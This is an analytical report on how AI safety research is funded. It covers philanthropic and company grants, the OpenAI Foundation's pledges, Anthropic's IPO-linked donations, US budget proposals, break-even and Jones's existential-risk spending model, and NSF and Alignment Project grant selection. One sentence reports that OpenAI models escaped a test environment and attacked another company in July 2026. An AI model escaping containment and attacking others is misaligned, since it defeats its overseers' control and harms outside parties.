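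Non-profits find it easier than universities to grow quickly because they can set their own salaries and hire experienced engineers without creating permanent academic posts. Resolution says it pays well above academic and non-profit norms, though it won't match the shares that frontier developers offer. Such pay could give young researchers on university contracts a strong reason to leave. More philanthropic money may therefore increase independent research but leave fewer people to teach and supervise new researchers.

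### What companies give to outside researchers

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to study how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. That December it announced the Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme run with Eric Schmidt that offered outside researchers grants of $100,000 to $2 million. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company.

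OpenAI's non-profit gave the University of California, Berkeley $950,000 for superalignment research in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The grant was probably part of the programme. But within five months of the programme's launch, OpenAI had reorganised, and recipients had lost the people there who were most likely to use their findings.

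Companies now often support outsiders through fellowships, which pay individuals for a limited period. OpenAI announced a safety fellowship in April 2026. Anthropic's equivalent offers funding, mentoring and computing resources for work on alignment, interpretability and AI security, and fellows usually publish their work, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026). A fellowship can give a newcomer a good start, but it offers less security than a multi-year grant, and a mentor from the company may well influence which question the fellow studies.

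Google and its DeepMind unit take students and fellows onto their research teams for several months, but these programmes cover AI in general. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes how Microsoft and Meta support academics with grants and partnerships, often under the label "responsible AI". The schemes have no meaningful total because their labels vary and much of the support is not in cash. Companies also pay into pooled funds, such as the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project is almost as much as its non-profit gave to all causes in 2024.

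### The OpenAI Foundation's pledges and payments

The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI. It owned shares and share rights in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, which makes it the largest American charity by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It paid out only $7.6 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025.

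Almost none of the 2025 money could have gone to AI safety research. Observer reports that the foundation gave $40.5 million that year to 208 non-profits through a fund for community organisations. That leaves about $500,000 for everything else, which is consistent with the bulletin's estimate of zero for AI safety. Another $50 million that the foundation gave in October 2026 did not fund safety research either. It went to 163 community groups to help them use AI in local services, the arts and journalism, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

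The foundation's promises are far larger. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience" but set no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion over the following year. By December it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. If that is right, the foundation has largely met its one-year target for approvals, and 2026 will be its first year of large payouts.

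It is unclear how much of the foundation's money will reach safety researchers, because it also funds disease research and studies of AI's economic effects. *Resilience in the age of AI*, by Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads the resilience programme, lists the programme's four areas: biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Only work on model safety is certain to count as AI safety research, although some studies of young people could too, for example if they test how chatbots respond to a teenager in distress. Zaremba wrote that the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but he did not divide the sum between the four areas. The bulletin's forecast of $250 million for 2026 seems to extrapolate from this total, so it probably overstates spending on safety.

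American private foundations generally have to spend about 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so the rule doesn't apply to it, but at 5% it would give more than $8 billion a year. It has a practical reason to give less, since its wealth is stock that isn't publicly traded and is therefore harder to sell. Even so, $1 billion a year is about 0.6% of its assets.

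### Spending inside the companies

Frontier developers publish safety research but do not routinely disclose what it costs them. Zaremba says that AI companies invest "substantial resources" in model safety, but gives no figure. The most specific public commitment was OpenAI's 2023 promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. This promise does not show how much OpenAI spent. When Leike resigned, he said his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed.

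AI companies' spending on safety is hard to measure, partly because it is unclear which work should count. Training a chatbot to refuse requests for help with making a weapon, for example, makes the model safer but also makes the product easier to sell to schools and businesses. A company could report a very large safety budget if it included all such training, or a small one if it included only the salaries of people who publish alignment papers, so outsiders can learn very little from a figure unless they know what it covers.

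Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, so it will have to publish regular accounts. American accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development costs, but not how much they spent on safety. Anthropic might disclose more voluntarily or under pressure from investors. Until developers agree on what counts as safety spending, any ratio of outside funding to company safety spending will be an estimate.

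### Would Anthropic's flotation increase giving?

Anthropic went public at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. TechCrunch estimated the charitable commitments of the company and its employees at around $156 billion, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, repeated the calculation a few days later, after the share price had fallen, and got $144 billion. Both figures measure the value of shares, not money that charities have received.

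About half of the $144 billion belongs to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic owns the fund and has given it 5% of the company's shares, which were worth about $74 billion on the day of Canelakes's estimate. The company has not said when the fund will distribute money or how much will go to AI safety. The first announced commitment, according to UA.News, is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers rather than AI safety. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the fund but said he would wait for evidence before getting too excited, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

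Employees' donations look like a more promising source of money for safety research. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme in which the company matches each share they pledge with up to three more. TechCrunch estimated that they had pledged about $23 billion in stock, and that matching would add about $53 billion. Anthropic has reserved over 550 million shares for the match, and Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company had shown the cost to prospective investors. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of this money will go to AI safety and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, but the donors have not yet chosen their recipients.

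Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged 80% of their shares in the company, worth $112 billion at the flotation price. The company's filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided the amounts, timing or recipients. TechCrunch left the pledges out of its total, which seems right.

Little of this wealth can be donated yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, and the founders may have to wait until November. Employees can put shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no deadline for passing the money on. A donor could therefore meet a pledge in full in 2027 without any money reaching a laboratory until 2035. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects AI donors to feel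 more urgency than earlier ones, but he notes that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes.

It is uncertain how much of this money will go to AI safety. At the price Canelakes used, employees' pledges and the company's match come to about $70 billion. If 1% of that went to AI safety over ten years, it would add $70 million a year, about a fifth of Coefficient's 2025 commitments. If 10% did over five years, it would add $1.4 billion a year, more than Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Current evidence isn't enough to tell which scenario is closer. Global health and animal welfare charities are also preparing to seek the money.

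Coefficient is increasing its grants partly so that organisations will be ready to use money from new donors, though it says it is unclear how much will arrive or when. This makes sense if the donations come, because research groups need time to hire and plan. If they come late or go elsewhere, groups that have grown quickly will have large payrolls to cover when their current grants end. Redwood, whose grant lasts two years, could face this problem as early as 2028.

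## How large a budget has been proposed, and on what reasoning?

Proposals for AI safety funding range from $26 million a year for one American agency to a third of what governments and large technology companies spend on AI research. Think tanks that ask for smaller sums usually list tasks and work out the cost of staff. Researchers who want the largest budgets compare safety with the rest of AI research, or estimate what a catastrophe would cost.

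### One third of AI research

In the best-known proposal, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Most of the paper's 25 authors are AI researchers.

The paper's main reason for the proposed budget is that developers can make models more capable by using more computing power, but cannot solve the main safety problems that way. People have to work on those problems directly, and few do. The paper cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. It also argues that preparing too early would do far less harm than being unprepared.

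These are reasons to spend more, but they don't explain why the share should be a third rather than a fifth or a half. The paper also describes the third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", which is somewhat confusing, because a company that spent a third of its budget on safety and the rest on capabilities would be spending twice as much on capabilities. The two amounts are equal only if the remaining third goes to something else.

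The target is also easier to reach than it looks, because the paper's list of topics goes well beyond AI safety research. It includes reducing bias, reflecting the values of different populations, and defending against cyberattacks and influence campaigns that use AI. A large technology company could count much of its existing security work toward the target.

Chinese and Western scientists made a similar demand in October 2023 as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings. Their statement, which appears in Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), calls on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on governments to spend at least as large a share on safety and governance research at universities and non-profits.

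This version would do more for independent research, because a government could meet it only by paying universities and non-profits, whereas it could meet the target in *Science* by expanding its own institute. The statement is unclear about what the government's third is a third of, though the natural reading is the government's own AI research budget.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls AI safety a global public good and urges states to support independent research on how to verify safety claims. Every country benefits from a public good whether or not it pays, so each has a reason to wait for others to pay. This is an argument for funding the research jointly, as the governments behind the Alignment Project do on a small scale.

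### What a third would mean in the United States

US federal spending on AI research outside defence was about $3 billion in fiscal year 2023, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge*. About $1.8 billion of that went to projects with AI as their core subject. A third would be about $1 billion a year if all the spending is counted, or about $600 million if only the core AI projects are.

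Funding clearly labelled for safety is a tiny fraction of either sum. CAISI's $15 million and the $10 million a year that the NSF planned for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems total 2.5% of $1 billion. The two budgets come from different years, but adjusting for that would not close the gap.

The NSF also supports safety work through its general grants. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimates that robustness receives about 6% of the agency's AI funding, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. Privacy has grown from 0.1% to about 5%. Even if all four count as safety and no project appears twice, the total is about 15%, so the NSF would have to more than double that share to reach a third of its AI funding.

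A much larger figure, $32 billion a year, sometimes comes up in the same debate. The National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that Congress created, set it as a target for all federal AI research outside defence, and in 2024 a group of senators proposed emergency funding to reach it. Safety would have been only one of many subjects funded, so the $32 billion was not a proposed safety budget. A third of it would be about $10.7 billion.

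### Fixed sums

The Institute for Progress reached its figure of $84 million a year for CAISI by pricing the tasks that the government's AI Action Plan gives the centre. It talked to organisations that test AI models and compared its estimates with staffing at Britain's AISI. Developing tests and standards would cost $24.6 million. Running the tests and tracking AI progress would cost $13.7 million. Sharing the results and working with industry and other countries would cost $10.2 million. Another $3.5 million would bring AI experts into government. Managers, support staff, overheads, contractors and computing account for the rest.

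This method makes the estimate easy to check, since a critic can dispute one task or salary without rejecting the whole sum. The think tank budgets only about $6 million for computing, or 8% of staff costs and overheads. The plan's cheaper version, at $26 million, would cover basic tests and standards but leave out many of the centre's other tasks.

The think tank also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on CAISI if it gave the centre the same share of government spending as Britain gives AISI. This looks too high, because AISI's budget was about $88 million in 2025/26 and US federal spending is roughly four times British government spending, so an equal share would be nearer $350 million.

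The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre called CAISI+. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The setup cost is high partly because the plan includes dedicated secure computing facilities for the centre.

In *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress for less, an extra $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing at NIST, CAISI's parent agency. NIST had already requested that amount itself.

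Requests like these often fail. President Biden asked for $50 million for CAISI's predecessor in fiscal year 2025, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024), but Congress provided $10 million. A draft House bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). Authorisation only permits the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate appropriation.

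Other proposals would fund research programmes instead of an agency. New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the federal government to coordinate $1.5 billion over five years for "neuro-symbolic" systems in safety-critical uses. Such systems combine neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit logical rules. A system that suggests drug doses, for example, could use a neural network to read a patient's notes and a fixed rule to block any dose above the legal limit. The institute argues that today's most versatile systems aren't reliable enough for safety-critical uses. Its proposal would concentrate a large sum on one technical approach, as ARIA's programme does in Britain. Much of the work would be building new systems rather than studying the ones people already use.

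The largest fixed sum is the $10 billion national programme that RAND, an American research organisation, examined in March 2026.

Some campaigners ask for funding without naming a sum. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked another company. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* responds by asking Congress to fund research on finding and managing the risks of AI systems, starting with the Reliable AI Research Act. That bill, which Senators Hassan and Banks introduced in December 2025, would require the Department of Homeland Security to run prize competitions in interpretability and robustness (U.S. Congress, *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, 2025).

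| Proposal | Sum | Where the money would mostly go |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, limited CAISI | $26m a year | In-house |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | $47.7m extra for one year | NIST, mostly in-house |
| Institute for Progress, full CAISI | $84m a year | In-house |
| Federation of American Scientists, CAISI+ | $67m to $155m a year, plus setup | In-house |
| Great American AI Act, draft | $100m a year for three years | CAISI |
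| New Lines Institute | $1.5bn over five years | Research on one technical approach |
| One third of US federal AI research | $600m to $1bn a year | Universities and non-profits, in the Dialogues' version |
| Programme examined by RAND | $10bn | National research programme |

Most of the proposed sums below $200 million a year would expand a government agency. University researchers would gain little from them directly, even if Congress approved them all.

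### Comparing the sums with industry spending

Campaigners often compare safety funding with technology companies' spending on data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) is about 0.005% of that.

The calculation is right, but capital spending is a poor comparison for research grants. It pays for buildings, chips and power equipment that companies will use for years, often to serve paying customers. A data centre that runs a retailer's website counts in full, although it has nothing to do with AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent much of their computing, so part of their research spending appears in the capital budgets of the companies that own the machines.

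Research spending is a fairer comparison. The four companies' annual reports for 2024 show about $210 billion of research and development. The Alignment Project's $36 million is about 0.017% of that, more than three times the first ratio but still very small. The $210 billion is too broad, since it includes research on products such as headsets and shopping software, and Amazon's figure of about $89 billion includes some of the cost of running its technology. But the Alignment Project's grants can last two years, so its annual share would be lower.

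The companies don't report how much of their research spending goes to AI. If it were a quarter, a third of that would be about $17.5 billion a year, roughly 17 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Companies would spend most of it on their own staff, because the proposal in *Science* doesn't require them to give any of it to outsiders.

Computing makes the target harder to define. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites an Epoch AI analysis in which Emberson and Edelman found that computing makes up most of AI companies' expenses. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion a year, $700 million of it on computing and the rest evenly across 300 researchers. If 100 of the researchers work on safety and use almost no computing, they make up a third of the staff but only a tenth of the budget. The company could honestly quote either number, so a pledge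 of one third means little unless the company specifies whether it covers money, people or computing.

### When would a programme pay for itself?

None of these ratios measures how much safety research is worth, since a country could waste a third of its AI budget on safety or solve the most important problems with 1%. Break-even analysis estimates how much harm a programme would have to prevent to cover its cost. The RAND study applied it to research on trustworthy AI under a range of assumptions about risks, benefits and costs, according to the summary in Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026).

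In the basic calculation, a programme pays for itself if it cuts the probability of a loss by at least the programme's cost divided by the size of the loss. A $10 billion programme would therefore need to take one percentage point off the chance of a $1 trillion loss, for example by lowering it from 5% to 4%. It would need to take off ten points for a $100 billion loss, but only a tenth of a point for a $10 trillion loss.

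Smaller accidents can also add up. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become a regular part of life, like industrial accidents. Earlier RAND work that he cites describes plausible incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more. To recover its cost, a $10 billion programme would have to prevent ten incidents of $1 billion each, or a thousand of $10 million. Jackson's centre at RAND receives gifts from Coefficient Giving and Longview, which also fund AI safety research, though RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

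Break-even analysis is useful because people who disagree about the risk can still agree on what the programme must achieve. A sceptic who puts the chance of a $1 trillion loss at only 0.5% can see that preventing that loss alone would not cover the programme's cost, even if the programme removed the risk entirely. But the method can't show whether the research will work, and it counts only what the programme adds to the safety work that would happen anyway.

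A programme can also pass the test and still be too large. Suppose the first $2 billion cuts the chance of a $1 trillion loss by 0.9 percentage points and the next $8 billion cuts it by only 0.2 more. The whole programme prevents $11 billion of expected losses for $10 billion, so it passes. But the last $8 billion prevents only $2 billion of expected losses, so a government would do better to stop after the first $2 billion.

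### Jones's model of existential risk

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) tried to find the best amount to spend instead of testing a given one. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in lost economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI is at least that high. Jones accepts that the comparison is loose and that 4% may not have been the right response to Covid.

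His model has one typical person who divides income *y* between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*. The person chooses *x* to make this total as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

The first term is the satisfaction the person gets from consumption now. *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, β reduces it because it lies in the future, and δ(x) is the chance of extinction, which falls as spending rises. The person should keep spending until the last dollar's loss of consumption equals its gain in the chance of survival. Jones rearranges that condition into a simpler formula:

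s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here *s* is the share of GDP that goes to safety, and effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more. For a rough answer, Jones assumes an effectiveness of 0.01 and a 1% risk of extinction. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is around 180 times the average person's yearly consumption of $56,000. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives an *s* of 1.8% of GDP.

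Jones's full model assumes that spending can remove only part of the risk and that each extra dollar removes less than the one before. In his baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The baseline also assumes that people place no value on future generations.

With these numbers, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. It falls to 8.3% if either the initial risk is 0.5% instead of 1% or a life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million. When Jones varied all the uncertain numbers at once, the best budget averaged above 8%. In his NBER working paper later that year, Jones kept his main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most cases.

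In the January 2025 version, which Jones labelled preliminary, the baseline spending costs more than it is worth by his own valuation. He puts GDP per person at about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it a year for ten years costs each person about $134,000. Removing the whole 1% risk would be worth $100,000 per person, but his formula implies that the spending would only lower the risk to about 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000. The likely cause is that the equation includes the safety benefits of ten years' spending but the cost of only one year's.

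This matters most for how effective spending must be to justify any budget. In Jones's equation, the best budget is zero if spending a full year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk. Including all ten years of costs raises that threshold to about 80%. Jones assumes 50%, so the best budget in his baseline case would then be zero. The same correction would cut his rough estimate from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18%, or about $50 billion a year, which is still far more than any of the proposals above.

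The zero result is weak evidence against a $10 billion programme because it depends on a guess about what trillions of dollars would achieve. A new field's first few billion may achieve much more per dollar than later spending. At $10 million each, Americans' lives are together worth about $3,400 trillion, so $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by three in a million. Under Jones's baseline, it would lower the chance by about one in a million, so research would need to be only about three times as effective as he assumes for the programme to break even, before counting any smaller disasters it prevents. That seems plausible when so few people work on the problem, but no one has measured how effective the research is.

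In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari stressed the "huge uncertainty" about the inputs to Jones's model. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give an exact figure. His estimate also covers spending on anything that reduces risk, such as better security or slower deployment, so even a correct total wouldn't be a budget for research grants.

Shulman and Thornley draw the more modest conclusion that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes than they do now. They rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use to judge road safety, rather than on longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future matter a great deal. Their argument is therefore easier for an elected government to accept. It supports an increase but doesn't show whether CAISI should have $84 million or a national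 programme should have $10 billion.

### Are there enough researchers?

More money won't produce more research if there is no one to hire. The Institute for Progress estimates that each technical employee costs $350,000 a year, so $1 billion a year would pay for about 2,900 people. The field would struggle to find that many quickly. If the money arrived all at once, some would raise the pay of existing safety researchers, and some would go to researchers who relabeled their existing projects as safety research.

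Oversubscribed programmes suggest that some talent is unused. About seven in eight of the teams that applied for the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants got nothing. More than 3,700 people applied for a policy fellowship whose latest group works on AI safety, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). The fellowship trains people to write policy proposals, though, so the number of applicants is weak evidence of how many people could run a laboratory. Application counts also include weak proposals and people who apply to several funders. The number of rejected proposals that reviewers thought were good enough to fund would be a better measure.

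The shortage also varies by subject. The Institute for Progress argues that government work on robustness and on backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) could add many more staff before the returns fell much. Both are open research problems on which teams can try many approaches at once. Research that needs a rare combination of skills, such as advanced mathematics and experience of training large models, will probably run short of people sooner.

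The supply of researchers takes more than one budget year to grow, since a doctoral student who starts because of a new grant may take five years to finish. A budget that rises steadily therefore gives universities more reason to train people than one that jumps and then falls. Coefficient Giving's commitments are on course to nearly triple in 2026, which will test how fast the field can expand. If salaries rise sharply while the amount of good research hardly changes, the field is short of researchers.

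Automation could ease the staff shortage. Resolution plans to have AI systems attempt proofs, and if that works, funders can buy computing in place of some of the staff they can't hire. But automation may only move the shortage to the people who choose the questions and check the answers. The Institute for Progress describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was flawed. An AI system could do some of that reading, but it may miss the same mistakes as the model under test if the two are similar.

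### Can funders spend it in time?

Public grants often move slowly, and AI models change within months. The Alignment Project took more than six months from its call for proposals to its awards. A study of one model's weaknesses may be out of date before the grant begins. Work on more general questions, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding something, should stay useful for longer.

The delay comes largely from how funders make decisions, since Coefficient approved the Resolution grant in six weeks. Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments also use prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it. For instance, a government could promise to pay for the first tool that reliably detects backdoors, without guessing which team will build it. But prizes work against independence from industry because they pay only at the end, and most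 university groups, unlike large companies, can't cover two years of salaries while they try to win.

### Could safety research make AI more dangerous?

Some safety research also helps developers build more capable systems. To test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, an evaluator has to get the best performance out of it. The Institute for Progress notes that this means experimenting with different setups around the model. A setup that makes a model better at hacking in a test may also make it better at ordinary programming. A method for finding out why a model makes mistakes could also help a company build a more capable model.

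Safety research can still be worthwhile when it also advances capabilities. Jackson argues that companies and countries that manage AI's risks well will gain more from it over time, because they will lose less to accidents. Someone who mainly fears ordinary accidents has two reasons to fund research that makes AI both safer and more useful, though the same research might do net harm in the view of someone who fears that capabilities are growing too fast to control.

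Funders can reduce the problem through their choice of projects. Research on how to detect dangerous models or shut them down does less to improve products than research on making models follow complex instructions. Funders could also restrict the publication of methods that make models more capable, but this would also let them hold back findings they dislike.

### Would public money replace company money?

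Public grants only save companies money if the companies would have paid for the research anyway. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that competition pushes companies to put their resources into more capable models, and that safety problems are too hard for them to solve alone. It cites the US National Institutes of Health, whose biomedical research led to more patents without displacing private investment. The example is encouraging but not decisive, because a new drug earns its maker money, while finding that a chatbot harms some users may cost its developer sales.

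CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* gives the standard economic argument for public research funding. Research benefits people outside the organisation that pays for it, so companies tend to do less of it than would be good for society. For example, a developer that finds a way to make models more honest pays for all the research, but its rivals can copy the method once it is published.

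How much safety work AI companies would fund themselves depends on who buys their products. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects governments and businesses to demand more safety because they tend to avoid risk. Consumers often can't judge how safe a product is, and some of the harm falls on other people. When a developer uses AI internally, no outside customer can complain, and governments can see very little. A bank will probably insist that its software supplier fix an AI system that leaks account details, so public money for that problem could easily replace private money. Public money is less likely to replace private money if it funds research on how chatbots affect teenagers, or on the systems that developers use internally to build their next models.

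## Who may apply, and who chooses the projects?

When a government shares the cost of research with private donors, someone has to decide how involved the donors may be in selecting projects. A funder firewall is a set of rules that stops whoever supplies the money from choosing projects or controlling results. The NSF set up one firewall for a safety programme it ran with two philanthropic organisations, and a different one for an earlier programme with Amazon. Britain's Alignment Project, whose funders include several AI companies, let its funders be more involved than either NSF programme did. The three programmes also differed in who could apply, which affects the research as much as the choice among applicants does.

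### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The NSF opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in February 2023 with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The NSF planned to award $20 million, half after a May 2023 deadline and half after a January 2024 deadline. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF for the programme, so taxpayers probably supplied about three-quarters of the money.

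NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, let applicants ask for up to $800,000 over three years or, for larger projects, up to $1.5 million over four years. It allowed for five of the smaller grants and four of the larger ones at each deadline, which would cost $10 million if all nine were awarded at their maximum amounts.

Each team had to explain in plain English what safety meant for its whole system, under what conditions the system would stay safe, and how to check that it did. A team working on a delivery robot might claim that the robot will keep a metre away from pedestrians as long as its cameras work, then test that claim in simulation and on a real robot. The NSF ruled out research on defending AI systems against attackers. A study of how people trick chatbots into breaking their rules would therefore not have qualified, although most definitions of AI safety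 research include such work.

Only American institutions could apply. They had to be accredited universities or colleges, or non-profits connected with research or education, such as independent laboratories and museums. Companies could not apply. Researchers of any nationality were eligible if they worked at an eligible institution, but Americans working at foreign universities were not.

The donors' employees could not take part in any proposal, even by collaborating unpaid or writing a letter of support. This prevented a donor from signalling to reviewers which team it preferred. The NSF ran the peer review and made the awards itself. It normally recruits three to ten outside experts to review each proposal. The donors could still observe the review and read the proposals, the anonymous reviews and the panel summaries. They also received the winners' annual and final reports.

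Watching gives donors much less influence than voting, but it is still of some use to a foundation with its own grants budget, which can see what the NSF turned down and fund it separately. This could help rejected applicants, but it could also make applicants cautious about criticising the donors' view of AI risk, since the donors would read their proposals and might be their best hope of a grant elsewhere.

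### What the NSF funded

On 31 October 2023, NSF (2023) announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million in total. They went to eleven projects, two more than planned, and averaged about $990,000. NSF lists only universities and a university research institute as recipients, so independent non-profits received nothing in that round, although they were eligible.

More of the projects dealt with robots, vehicles and power grids than with chatbots. A University of Virginia team, for example, planned to stress-test self-driving software with rare but realistic traffic situations. Two projects focused on generative AI, including one at Harvard on systems like ChatGPT. Part of the reason for this imbalance is probably that the NSF demanded precise guarantees, and it is easier to define a safe distance for a car than a safe answer from a chatbot.

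The NSF seems to have made second-round awards, but it does not appear to have announced a total. CPS-VO, an online community for researchers of computer-controlled physical systems, lists a project with the programme's label next to an award that began in October 2024. If the NSF kept to its plan, about $9.1 million was left for this round. The agency has since archived its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page. This looks like a scheduled end rather than a cancellation, since the call covered only fiscal years 2023 and 2024, and some of the grants could run until 2028.

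### The Alignment Project's applicants

The Alignment Project accepted universities, non-profits and companies from any country if they passed its checks. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60.

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage | Share of all applications |
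|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 800 | | |
| Shortlisted | 101 | About 13% | About 13% |
| Funded | 60 | 59% | About 7.5% |

Across all its programmes, the NSF funded about 11,000 of the 55,000 proposals it received each year, or 20%. The Alignment Project looks much more selective, but the comparison is a little unfair because applying was so easy. Its first stage asked for a few short statements, the longest 500 words. An NSF proposal includes a project description of up to 15 pages, and the agency estimates that an application takes 120 hours on average. If all 800 Alignment Project applicants had spent that long, they would have used 96,000 hours, or roughly 50 years of full-time work. Only the 101 shortlisted teams had to write a full proposal.

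The quick first stage meant that reviewers rejected about 700 teams on very little information. The AI Security Institute told applicants that it would not give unsuccessful teams individual feedback, so most never learned what was wrong with their ideas. The NSF, by contrast, sends every applicant anonymous reviews of their proposal.

Funding all 41 teams that were shortlisted but turned down would have cost about £18 million more, at the average grant of £450,000. That gives some idea of how much more good work there was to fund. It is an upper estimate for this group, since some teams presumably had real faults that only showed up in the full proposal, but it leaves out any good proposals among the 700.

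The Alignment Project's grants were probably about as large per year as the NSF's. They averaged £450,000, assuming that the 60 projects shared the whole £27 million, and usually last no more than two years. The NSF's averaged $990,000, or about £740,000 at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its contribution, but could last three or four years.

Shorter grants are less useful to a professor, however. The Alignment Project pays for doctoral students only while they work on the funded project, so a short grant may not cover a whole doctorate, which can take four years. It also expected projects to start within two weeks of signing, although teams could ask for more time to recruit. These terms suit a group that already has a postdoctoral researcher available.

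### The funders' criteria and OpenAI's $7.5 million

The Alignment Project's guidance let each funder score applications by its own criteria, but OpenAI said that its $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) gift would not influence selection. According to the company's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the money would pay for more of the projects that experts had already vetted. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps administer the gift.

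Both statements can be true, because funders did not have to use their own criteria. When OpenAI announced its gift, applications had been closed for five months and the shortlist had long been finished. If the selectors had ranked the proposals and had enough money for the top 48, another £5.6 million would have paid for about 12 more at the average grant. The institute could have funded the next proposals on the list without showing any to OpenAI.

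OpenAI's statement covers only its own money in that round, though. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were in the coalition before the call opened, and either could have scored applications under the guidance, but it is unknown whether they did. The institute did not match projects to funders in its announcement or list the funders' criteria in its guidance.

A funder can have harmless reasons for using its own criteria. CIFAR, the charity that runs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, paid for four projects, all led from Canadian universities. One would expect a Canadian public programme to prefer Canadian researchers, and three of the four leaders already held AI chairs from CIFAR. The venture capital funds in the coalition also need their own criteria, because they must judge whether a company is worth investing in. But the same clause would also allow an AI company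 to give low scores to proposals to test its own products, which would be far more worrying.

*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that each of the four Canadian projects gets $165,000 for one year and may get a second year of funding. Funding all four comes to $660,000 for one year and would come to $1.32 million for two, so neither total matches the $1 million in the title. That figure may include computing or assume that only some of the projects continue.

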